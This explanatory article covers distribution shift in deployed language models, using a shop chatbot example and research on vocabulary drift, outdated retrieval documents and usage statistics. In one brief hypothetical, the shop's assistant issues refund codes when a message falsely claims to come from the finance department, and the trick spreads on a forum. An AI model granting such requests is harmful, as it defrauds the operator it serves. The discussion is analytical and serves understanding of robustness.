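# Distribution shift in deployed language models: semantic, adversarial, usage-pattern and model drift

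## What does it mean for a deployed language model's inputs to shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train or test a machine-learning system and the data the system receives in use. "Distribution" here means which inputs occur, how often, and which answers go with them. A test score predicts performance in use only if the distribution stays roughly the same. This condition is hard to meet for language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job (fine-tuning). They test it on a fixed set of questions, then release it to people who may type anything.

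Suppose an online appliance shop uses a language model to answer customer chats on its website. Its engineers fine-tune the model on past conversations and test it on a thousand others. Of the test requests, 90% are routine, such as tracking a parcel or returning an item, and 10% are hard, such as a warranty dispute over a part from a different order.

Some months later, the shop starts selling a vacuum cleaner called the Otter and shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers now use "Otter" to mean a vacuum cleaner, and the correct answer to whether they can return something after three weeks changes from yes to no. This is semantic shift, a change in words, meanings, topics or facts relative to the training data. Then the shop opens the chat window to trade customers, who paste in whole invoices and carry on for twenty messages, and hard requests rise to three in ten. This is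 usage-pattern shift, a change in who uses the model, for which tasks and in what form of interaction. Somebody finds that the assistant issues a refund code when a message claims to come from the finance department, and posts the wording on a forum, where others copy it. This is adversarial shift, a change caused by people who choose inputs because they make the system fail.

Meanwhile, the company that supplies the model installs a newer version under the same name, and a message that got a correct reply on Monday gets a different one on Tuesday. This change in a deployed system's behaviour on the same inputs is called model drift. The system changes rather than its inputs, so model drift is not strictly an input shift, but it breaks the same assumption as the other changes, that the test results describe the system customers are using.

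Mistakes in such a deployment can cost money. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) attributes the error to a missing check against the airline's actual policies, and nothing in its account suggests a shift. At the shop with the shortened return period, a shift could cause the same kind of error even though the assistant passed every test on the day of its release.

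### Several reference distributions

An input is shifted only relative to some reference distribution, and a language model has several. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, give each training stage its own distribution: pretraining, instruction fine-tuning, later training on human preferences, and any further fine-tuning for a particular job. An input x is out-of-distribution for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below some threshold τₖ. Their broader claim in this position paper is that systems able to look things up and check their own work can handle shifts that no adjustment of the model can. The definition is useful even if one rejects that claim.

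Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Such an input can resemble the pretraining text but be unlike any of the instruction examples. If the model then does badly, they class the result as a failure to follow instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. More text about programming would presumably help little, but a few hundred examples in the unusual format might help a lot. The same applies to the trade customer's pasted invoice. Web text contains plenty of invoices, but the shop's old conversations contain hardly any, and its thousand test conversations perhaps none.

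Those test conversations are also a reference distribution, one that includes more than the questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines a language-model benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. By that definition, the shop can shift its own evaluation by replacing a human grader with a second language model. The score may then change even if the assistant and its customers stay the same.

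This comparison is hard to make in practice. Nearly every long message is new, so its exact probability is tiny under any distribution, and a threshold has to be based on some notion of similarity. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, points out that there is no standard measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, and so no straightforward measure of the distance between two collections of sentences. The reference data are also often unavailable, because developers of proprietary models seldom publish their pretraining text, which Wang and colleagues call partially observable or unobservable.

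Published research has this problem too. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classified 619 experiments from 449 papers. They needed a category called "assumed shift" for studies that claim a difference between training and test data without verifying it, sometimes because the researchers had no access to the training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers avoid this problem by training a character-level model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding typing errors to the test stories. They can be nearly certain that these inputs are new to the model, whereas nobody can be that certain with a model trained on much of the web.

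One workable compromise is to measure shift against a dataset that the operator holds in full. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measure how users' prompts move away from those in the instruction fine-tuning set, and they list customer service among the deployments most exposed to this shift. The shop could similarly compare its current traffic with its old conversations. This would show how far the traffic had moved from those conversations, but not how it differs from the pretraining data.

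### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data moves. Let x be an input and y the right answer to it. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how often each input x occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer to x. In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, as when customers ask different questions but the right answer to each question stays the same. In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes and, in the pure case, p(x) stays fixed, as when customers ask the same questions as before but the right answers have changed. Hupkes and colleagues call it a *full shift* when both change together.

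*Label shift* comes from splitting the same joint distribution the other way, into p(y) · p(x|y). The frequency of the answers, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs that go with each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. Michel's example is diagnosis, where the illness y produces the symptoms x. In an epidemic, more patients have the disease, but its symptoms are the same. If the shop used a model to sort messages by department, a courier strike could cause label shift, because the "lost parcel" category would become more common while the messages in it would read as they did before.

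Different kinds of shift allow different repairs. Under covariate shift, an engineer can reuse old labelled examples by weighting each one by q(x)/p(x), its frequency in the new traffic divided by its frequency in the old. This reweighting fails under concept shift because some of the old labels are now wrong. Michel notes that reversing every label in a yes-or-no task would still count as a "distribution shift" in the broad sense, although no single model could do well both before and after the reversal.

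### How the four kinds fit

Semantic shift can be concept shift or something closer to covariate shift. A changed fact is concept shift. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model trained before 2023 that, when asked which team Messi plays for, may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. New vocabulary looks more like covariate shift, since a question about the Otter's filter is a new question. But the usual correction for covariate shift, reweighting by q(x)/p(x), fails here. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, state that it requires any text with some chance of appearing in the new traffic to have had some chance of appearing in the old. Questions about the Otter had no chance of appearing in the old traffic, so calculating their weight would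 mean dividing by zero.

Whether a shift counts as concept shift or covariate shift depends on what one includes in the input x. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. If x is only the phrase, the correct answer changes between the two sets of reviews. If x also includes a tag for the product type, there are two different inputs, each with a stable answer, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift (or no shift, if both tags already occur in training). Adding a date does the same for the Messi example. This changes the type of shift but doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model that reads today's date still has no training text from last month.

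Usage-pattern shift is mostly covariate shift, and Seegmiller and Preum treat it that way. The shop's move from 90% routine requests to 70% is a simple case that Michel calls sub-population shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the groups' weights change. Trade customers complicate this, because "Can I cancel this order?" may have one right answer for a household and another for a firm with a supply contract. If the assistant receives only the words, p(y|x) changes as the mix of senders changes. Lin and colleagues analyse this situation. The covariate-shift assumption may fail for the text alone but hold once one includes facts outside the text, such as who wrote it. It can also fail because the numerical representation inside a model drops information that a human reader would have used. Corrections that ignore the missing variables can then overestimate performance on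 the new traffic.

Adversarial shift also meets the definition of covariate shift, because the right response to a fraudulent refund request is still a refusal, as it was last year, and only the frequency of such requests has changed. But the label seems to fit adversarial shift worst of all, because the formal types assume that p(x) is set from outside the system, while an attacker picks x by looking at where the system fails. An average under a fixed p(x) is therefore the wrong measure. If one message in a thousand is a refund trick and the trick always works, the overall success rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, while every person who tries it gets the money. A better measure is the worst expected loss over a set of distributions that an attacker could bring about, which Michel writes as a maximum over q in a set Q. Using this measure requires someone to decide which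 distributions belong in Q.

Model drift is a change in f, the function that maps inputs to answers, so it falls outside the formal types, which all describe changes in data. For a deployed assistant, f has to include more than the model's weights. Operators usually give the model standing instructions that it reads before each customer's message, and editing those instructions changes the answers customers get to the same question. The edit could reasonably be called a change of input, because the model receives different text, but customers would see it as a change in the assistant. Following the customers' view, f includes the instructions and serving software, while users' messages, retrieved documents and tool results count as inputs.

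### Clashing names

The phrase "model drift" has at least two other uses. In the monitoring of machine-learning systems, it often means that a fixed model's accuracy decays as the data drift, which is nearly the reverse of the definition above. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) study this decay in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* under the names "model decay" and "performance drift". Bajaj's class "Model Drift" in *Evaluation Blindness* is broader and includes silent updates by the supplier, drift in the inputs, and the loss of quality as prompts get longer.

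Bajaj's grouping is reasonable in that these cases all look alike to the operator, who sees outputs change though nobody on the team has touched the weights. But the cases need different remedies. The shop can ask for the old version back if the supplier has swapped the model, but that won't help if the change comes from the arrival of trade customers. Bajaj's class also leaves out updates that the operator knows about, which can change behaviour just as much as silent ones. Using "model drift" only for changes in f avoids both problems.

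Terminology also conflicts between papers in other ways. Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for what most authors call concept shift. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) use "semantic shift" for a change in p(y|x), including the appearance of a class absent from the training data, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained on cats and dogs. Under that definition, new product names and topics are not necessarily semantic shift, though they can be in the everyday linguistic sense.

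### Separating the inputs from the update

At the end of its year the shop finds that the assistant resolves fewer requests than it did in testing. Both the traffic and the model have changed. Write R(P, f) for the success rate of system f on input mix P, with subscript 0 for the time of testing and 1 for the present. Then

R(P₁, f₁) − R(P₀, f₀) = [R(P₁, f₀) − R(P₀, f₀)] + [R(P₁, f₁) − R(P₁, f₀)]

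The left-hand bracket is the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the old system, and the right-hand bracket is the effect of changing the system on the new inputs. The identity is exact because R(P₁, f₀), the old system's success on today's traffic, appears once with each sign and cancels.

Suppose the old model succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 60% of hard ones, and the updated model succeeds on 97% and 50%. Testing used 90% routine requests and 10% hard ones, so the old model scored 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. The same calculation gives the scores for the other combinations.

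| Input mix | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Test mix: 90% routine, 10% hard | 91.5% | 92.3% |
| Live mix: 70% routine, 30% hard | 84.5% | 82.9% |

The success rate that customers experience has fallen by 8.6 points, from 91.5% to 82.9%. The change in inputs accounts for 7.0 of them and the update for the remaining 1.6. Yet anyone who compares the two models on the old test mix sees the update as an improvement of 0.8 points. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake. The update gains 2 points on routine requests and loses 10 on hard ones, so it pays off only while hard requests make up less than one sixth of the traffic. The test set sits below that line and the live traffic above it. (An unrepresentative mix is only one of the reasons why evaluations miss changes in use.)

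The share of the drop attributed to each step depends on the order of the steps. If the update comes first, it adds 0.8 points and the change of inputs then subtracts 9.4, for the same total drop of 8.6. The two orders differ by 2.4 points in what they attribute to each step. This difference arises only from the combination of the two changes: an extra 20% of traffic is now hard, and the model has become worse at hard requests relative to routine ones. For deciding whether to keep the update, the formula's order is the right one because it judges the update on the traffic the shop has now.

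An average can also hide a large drop for one group. Singh and colleagues imagine a prediction algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another, a small gap that may hide a harmful drop for some group of patients. Similarly, the shop's average drop of 1.6 points includes a 10-point drop on hard requests.

So far we have assumed that the right answers don't change. Singh and colleagues hold the algorithm fixed and split a change in performance into a covariate part, which comes from a change in the inputs, and an outcome part, which comes from a change in p(y|x). Combining their split with the formula above lets us account for a change in performance in three steps, by changing first the inputs, then the right answers, then the system. If the shorter return period makes the old model's answers wrong on 10% of all routine requests, and it used to get those right, its success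 rate on routine requests drops from 95% to 85%. Its success rate on live traffic drops from 84.5% to 77.5%, which is another seven points, with no change in the model or the questions.

The answer step is harder to measure than the others. An engineer can run two models on any message, but cannot say what the right answer to a question about the Otter was before the Otter existed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift (2023)* therefore compares the old and new input-answer relations over a shared distribution of inputs, and attributes the rest of the performance change to the change in x.

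The formula also assumes that the old system would have received the same messages as the new one. This is reasonable for single questions, but in a long conversation each message responds to what the assistant has just written, and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, users adapt their prompts to a model's outputs. If the updated assistant gives vaguer replies, customers will send longer and angrier follow-ups, which the shop's engineers will count as hard requests. Some of the seven points attributed to the inputs would then have been caused by the update.

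## How do language and facts move away from the training data?

A model's pretraining text ends at some date, but language and facts keep changing. Four processes make up most semantic shift. New words and names appear, such as "COVID-19". Old words acquire new meanings, as when "sick" becomes a compliment. Sentence structure or genre changes, as when an appliance shop's customers start dictating their complaints instead of typing them, which produces long sentences without punctuation. Facts also change, including who is pope and how long a customer has to return a vacuum cleaner.

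New words and altered sentence structure are covariate shift, and changed facts are concept shift. New meanings can be either, depending on how much context counts as part of the input. For example, "Is the Otter safe around children?" used to be a question about an animal, but at the shop it is now about a vacuum cleaner. Comparing old inputs with new ones can reveal only covariate shift. Customers ask about returns in the same words as they did before the shop cut its return period to 14 days, so their messages don't show that the old answer is now wrong.

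### Three measures of linguistic drift

*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) proposed three measures of change in the inputs. Each scores a single new text against a training set.

*Vocabulary drift* is the average surprise of the text's content words (mostly nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), given how often each occurs in the training set:

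V(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p_train(w)

The sum runs over the n content words w in x. If "return" and "parcel" each make up one in a hundred content words in the shop's old conversations, a message with just those two content words scores ln 100, or about 4.6. Replacing "parcel" with a word that makes up one in a million raises the score to 9.2. The score doesn't depend on similarity of meaning, so many old messages about happy dogs would not lower the score of a new one about an ecstatic beagle.

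*Structural drift* replaces each word with its part of speech and measures how predictable the resulting sequence of m tags is:

S(x) = −(1/m) · Σ log p_train(tagᵢ | tagᵢ₋₁, …, tagᵢ₋₄)

The probabilities come from sequences of five part-of-speech tags in the training set. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" and "Usually, she is recognized by the audience" share almost no words, but their tags appear in nearly the same order, so the structural drift between them is low.

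*Semantic drift* uses RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. For each content word in x, the measure takes the average cosine distance between the word's vector in x and its vectors in the training set, then averages the results over all content words in x. For example, the vector for "sick" near "guitar solo" should be far from the vector for "sick" near "fever".

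Other researchers use "semantic drift" to describe a long generated answer that goes off topic. The term is also easily confused with "semantic shift", which in work on detecting unfamiliar inputs refers to classes not seen in training.

To see whether the scores predict accuracy, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether a product review was positive or whether one sentence followed from another. They tested each model on other product categories, later years or other genres, such as testing a model trained on telephone transcripts on fiction. They then fitted a logistic regression that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the three scores, using only held-out examples from the model's own domain. The average of those chances over a new domain is the predicted accuracy. The table shows the error of these predictions as a percentage of the error made by assuming that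 accuracy will not change.

| | Product categories | Review years | Genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy (points) | −1.04 | −0.20 | −1.83 |
| Error with best single earlier measure | 71.4% | 91.8% | 96.8% |
| Error with the three measures together | 52.4% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| Error with distances inside the fine-tuned model | 81.9% | 236.7% | 141.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a 16.8% mean reduction in prediction error, is the average of cuts of about 27%, 8% and 16% between the second and third rows. The predictions were of model accuracy, which barely changed, falling by a fifth of a percentage point across the years. The three scores also do little to identify individual mistakes. They ranked a text the model got right above one it got wrong about 60% of the time for reviews and 53% for sentence pairs, where chance would give 50%. Distances computed inside the fine-tuned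 model ranked individual texts much better (68% to 83%) but gave the poor accuracy forecasts in the last row, and a shop that rents its model from a supplier usually cannot compute them. The shop would mainly learn from the three scores whether its customers' words, sentences or meanings have changed. All three describe p(x), so a change in return policy would not affect them.

### Early studies of ageing models

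In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a language model predicts text as its training data ages. They trained one model on text up to September 2017 and another on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. They compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among at each step. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 16% higher on a larger one and 8% higher on scientific abstracts, and the gap widened with each month.

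The older model did worst on new words. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were frequent in the test articles but rare or absent in training, such as "Novichok". The model's perplexity on these words was about 110, against 22 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first occurrence was still in the model's context and over 2,700 if it was not. A model can evidently copy a word from its context without having trained on it, and retrieval relies on the same ability.

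Increasing a model's size from 287 million to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity overall, but perplexity still rose over time at the same rate. Both models are tiny by present standards, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase would do.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) found in *Time Waits for No One!* that how much performance fine-tuned classifiers lost over time depended heavily on the task. For eight tasks, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on data from one period and tested it on data from another. Over five years the loss ranged from 1 point of F1 (a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall) for predicting Yelp ratings to 40 points for telling Republican politicians' tweets from Democratic ones. A classifier fine-tuned on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about what random guessing would score, while one fine-tuned on 2020 tweets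 scored 78.0. Some of this gap may be due to label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate changes in language from changes in the task, which they considered hard to do.

Training the model on recent unlabelled text before fine-tuning it on the old labelled examples raised the score on the tweets from 48.4 to 50.8. The same method added over nine points on a task with scientific abstracts, but text from 1980–1999 helped almost as much as text from 2010–2016, so most of the benefit came from training on scientific prose, whatever its date. Recent labelled examples worked much better, but they are more expensive.

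### Natural context drift

A model's age should matter less when it has the relevant passage in front of it. Lazaridou and colleagues found that models trained on data up to the end of 2008 and up to the end of 2009 scored the same on reading-comprehension questions about news from 2009. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) reached a much more worrying conclusion, stated in their paper's title, *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*.

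One study used six question-answering datasets built on Wikipedia passages and collected earlier or later versions of each passage from Wikipedia's revision histories. It tested eight models with public training data, which made it possible to measure how similar each version was to the same article's text in a model's training data. Similarity scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were grouped into ten bins. On all but one dataset, the study excluded questions that a model could answer without the passage. Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went from 71.1% correct in the most similar bin to 12.5% in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, and the average across models fell by over 30%.

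The abstract of this paper's preprint mentions "slopes exceeding 70", which is easy to misread as a 70% decline. The slope is that of a line fitted to accuracy against similarity, so 70 means 70 percentage points across the whole similarity scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 points for each step of 0.1. OLMo 2's accuracy on BoolQ fell 58.6 points over eight such steps, which works out to a slope of about 73. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions slopes.

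The 12.5% accuracy on BoolQ needs cautious interpretation for other reasons too. Guessing yes or no should get about half the questions right, so the model presumably often chose "unanswerable", which the instructions also allowed. BoolQ is also the dataset where Wu and colleagues kept the questions that models could answer unaided. A very small share of the passages come from vandalism that other editors reversed, and these are probably concentrated in the least similar bins. However, human readers' accuracy did not consistently fall as similarity decreased on the four datasets where Wu and colleagues checked it, which suggests that most passages remained answerable. Model accuracy also declined much less steeply on HotpotQA, where questions require combining several facts (a slope of 24, against 67 for BoolQ).

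The two findings can both be right, because a news article from next year resembles last year's articles in most respects, whereas a paragraph with a similarity of 0.15 to its own encyclopedia entry is unusual. Small open models seem to handle unfamiliar versions of a text less well, but this does not show that a year of ordinary ageing lowers scores by tens of points. Nor does it show that the largest current models lose as much, since nobody outside their developers can measure the distance to their training data.

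### New words and fuzzy cutoffs in recent models

Newer models still struggle with new words. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) covers Chinese coinages, old words with new meanings and several kinds of wordplay. The best of 18 models, Kimi-K2.5, scored 67.74% on writing definitions. For some kinds of expression, models could explain the meaning but gave a synonym instead of the original form behind the expression. *KoNeoBench* (2026) reports that different models do substantially worse on new Korean words than on established ones. In *NeoN* (2025), which used Polish words registered in 2024, two models wrote better definitions when given more sentences containing the word. For the shop, a short description of the Otter in the assistant's instructions may help more than waiting months for a newer model.

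Developers publish a "knowledge cutoff" for their models, but it only approximates where a model's factual knowledge ends. Actual knowledge may extend a few months past the cutoff, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). *LLMLagBench* (2025) adds that models can output a cutoff date that is too early and still generate made-up events from far beyond their training period. Knowledge can also stop short of the cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models, whose data end around 2023, on 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways. Some answers were right for that year and others only for earlier years, so no single cutoff date fit all the facts tested.

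### Does newer training text solve the problem?

Training on newer text supplies missing facts. When Lazaridou and colleagues asked models who held various government posts in 2019, those whose pretraining text ended earlier were substantially less accurate. Retraining every few months therefore helps, but it may not solve the whole problem.

Models can keep giving outdated facts even when they know about a change. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models use the new one. Most of the models that could describe the change when a question named the reform still answered from the old map when the question didn't mention it. Tests that name the reform therefore overestimate how well a model will answer someone who types an old address, while plain questions make the model look ignorant of a fact it can produce. When the prompt contained no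 date, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer in 89–100% of cases for places that the reform had merged into others. Muse-Glimmer and three Claude models (Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1) did so in 6–70% of cases, which fell to 0–38% when their system prompt included a date after the reform.

*ViAdminShift* suggests that this happens because decades of text use the old map and only the most recent text uses the new one. That explanation is plausible, but the paper did not examine the models' training data. Fixing the imbalance would take many documents about the new map, or training that favours recent documents, rather than just more text of every age.

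### Search and retrieval

The other remedy is to let the model look things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best matches in the prompt. Web search works in much the same way.

The system first has to recognise that a question needs looking up. *LLMLagBench* warns that models with search may miss this when the wording doesn't mention time, as in "Who is the pope?" For the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Three of these assistants named Francis as pope after his death, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2025). The German broadcaster DW's account of its part in the study, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, reports that Olaf Scholz was still named as chancellor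 a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. About a fifth of all answers had major accuracy problems, but this figure combines outdated information with invented details, and the study tested the products as they were in mid-2025.

Even when the system searches, it may retrieve an outdated document. In tests for *HoH* (2025), retrieval methods returned outdated passages more than half the time, slightly more often than current ones when the ranking ignored dates. This is unsurprising, because an old policy and its replacement use nearly the same words. The outdated passages also harmed the final answers more than merely distracting passages did.

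*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how much harm a single old document can do. The researchers collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official sources had reversed an earlier position. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. With a current document in the prompt, the four open models tested across these fields followed it in 97–100% of trials, so retrieval does repair missing facts. The researchers then took questions that a model already answered correctly and added one outdated document. In medicine, this overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. Adding an instruction to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, which was nearly always right without a document, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical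 answers.

Instructions of that kind are common, since operators add retrieval so that documents will override what the model learned in training. The shop's assistant is supposed to answer from the returns page, but if the search brings up last year's page, following the instruction produces the wrong answer.

Dating the document helped little when Ahmed and colleagues tested 50 of the reversals. They kept the old document fixed and changed only the supposed date of the question, so that the guidance was either still in force or already withdrawn, but the models' answers barely changed. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. Smaller models improved less. The larger models could therefore apply a stated expiry date, but they seldom inferred one from the dates of the document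 and the question.

Filtering documents before the model reads them is a partial solution. Ahmed and colleagues ranked search results by recency as well as relevance, which cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top. Always preferring the newest document would also be a mistake where sources disagree for reasons other than age, such as disputed opinions or ambiguous questions. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of conflict.

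Publishing the 14-day policy is therefore not enough while the shop's 30-day page still turns up in searches. Deleting the old page would remove the conflict, but a customer who bought a vacuum cleaner the day before the change may still be entitled to 30 days. It is safer to keep both pages and state on each which purchase dates it covers.

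## How does the use of a model change after release?

After release, a model's users and their requests change. New people start using it, often from other countries and in other languages. Existing users find new tasks and learn how to phrase them. The provider adds features, such as image generation, that make new kinds of request possible. Conversations get longer, and some of the input comes from other software rather than a person. Updating a source such as a returns page corrects the answers to old questions, but doesn't prevent these changes.

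### What people ask for

The best figures on usage come from the providers, because they hold the logs. To protect privacy, providers use language models to sort the messages into categories. Each provider uses its own categories, so the safest comparisons are between different dates in one provider's data.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about a million messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans and scaled the results up to total traffic.

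| Messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |

A test set split evenly between work and personal questions would have matched this traffic in 2024 but badly misrepresented it a year later. Although the share of work messages fell by 20 points, their number more than tripled. If a model consistently failed on 5% of work messages, those failures would have risen from about 11 million to 36 million a day. A developer who shifted testing from work to personal use to match the new shares would have tested work messages less while these failures increased.

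Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift toward personal questions came mainly from changes over time within each cohort of users who joined together, rather than from the arrival of new users. Writing also fell from 36% of messages to 24%, while searches for information rose from 14% to 24%, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

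Relationships and personal reflection, a use that OpenAI has described as growing, made up only 1.9% of messages in the study, but 1.9% of June 2025 traffic is about 50 million messages a day.

More recent data show little change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and other uses followed its earlier trend in the first quarter of 2026. The current edition of the data, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers July 2024 to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A programmer who moves from the chat window to Codex disappears from the series, so a falling share of technical questions could mean that people are doing more programming with OpenAI's models.

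The March edition of the Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, compared a week in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on the Claude website, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Work, the only other category, must therefore have stayed at about 46%. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, partly because coding was moving to the interface that developers use to connect Claude to their own software.

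Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the mix of tasks had changed mainly in how common each task was. An engineer could correct for that by reweighting old test results, as long as the test set has enough examples of each task. The wording of requests within a task may also have changed, but an engineer could not detect that from task frequencies.

Some of the three-month change may also have been seasonal. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter breaks in some countries, and part of the rise in personal use to a wave of casual new users. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled continuously instead of for a week at a time, and found strong cycles. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times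 as common as on an average day in May. An operator who compares a Tuesday with a Saturday will find a larger shift in personal use than the one between November and February. The appliance shop should expect more returns in January, and compare this January with the last one.

### New users and practised users

Claude and ChatGPT differ in which users raise the share of personal use. On Claude, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier, so an influx of newcomers raises the personal share. On ChatGPT, the personal share rose among existing users. These findings don't contradict each other. Chatterji and colleagues followed cohorts over time, while Anthropic compared old and new users in a single week, and its old users included only those who had stayed. Still, a developer who assumed that every service changes the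 same way would look for the cause of a shift in the wrong group of users.

Language is probably the clearest change that newcomers bring. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had gained the most in relative terms since July 2023. An English test set doesn't measure how well a model works in these languages, even if it covers the topics these users ask about. Users' ages are shifting too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in France and Czechia, the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points in a year.

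People who keep using a model also change how they use it. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence of change, because it counts every kind of task a user has ever tried, even if they asked for a picture once and never did so again, and so it cannot fall.

Users seem to get better results with experience. Anthropic found that conversations by people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. Comparing people who were doing the same narrowly defined task reduced the gap to about 3 points, and adding controls for the model, country and type of use brought it to 4. However, Claude itself rated which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have left before they could count as experienced.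 If the advantage is real, usage-pattern shift can raise a success rate as well as lower it. For example, if experienced users went from 40% to 60% of the traffic and succeeded 4 points more often than everyone else, the overall rate would rise by 0.8 points with no change to the model, enough to hide a small regression.

### Long conversations and agents

Most test sets consist of single questions with single answers. In a conversation, the model receives everything that came before, including its own replies, each time it answers. By the twentieth message, much of the input is text the model wrote. An early misreading, such as mistaking a trade customer for a household customer, stays in that text and can affect every later answer unless the customer notices and corrects it. A test set of opening messages cannot reveal this kind of error, even if it matches live traffic perfectly in topic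 and wording.

Software agents change the input further. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reading their output. After one instruction from a person, the model may read file listings, error messages, web pages and database records, none of which were written as questions.

In Anthropic's June report, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. The median session that produced one in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, contained a single human prompt. Anthropic also had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and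 the rest came from a different mix of tasks. The gap persisted when both products ran on a Sonnet model, so Claude Code users' choice of stronger models doesn't fully explain it.

In the thirteen-round version, the writer has twelve chances to catch a mistake before it spreads, while an agent has to catch its own mistakes. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time and no step can repair an earlier one, a 13-step job succeeds 88% of the time and a 50-step job 61%. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps are not independent and agents do repair some of their errors. But they show why a model that looks nearly perfect on single questions can be unreliable at whole jobs.

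Agents also make usage harder to measure. Claude Code breaks coding work into many small calls to the model, and the Economic Index labels these as separate tasks. When one programmer starts using an agent, measured coding use will surge if a monitor counts calls but may fall if it counts human messages.

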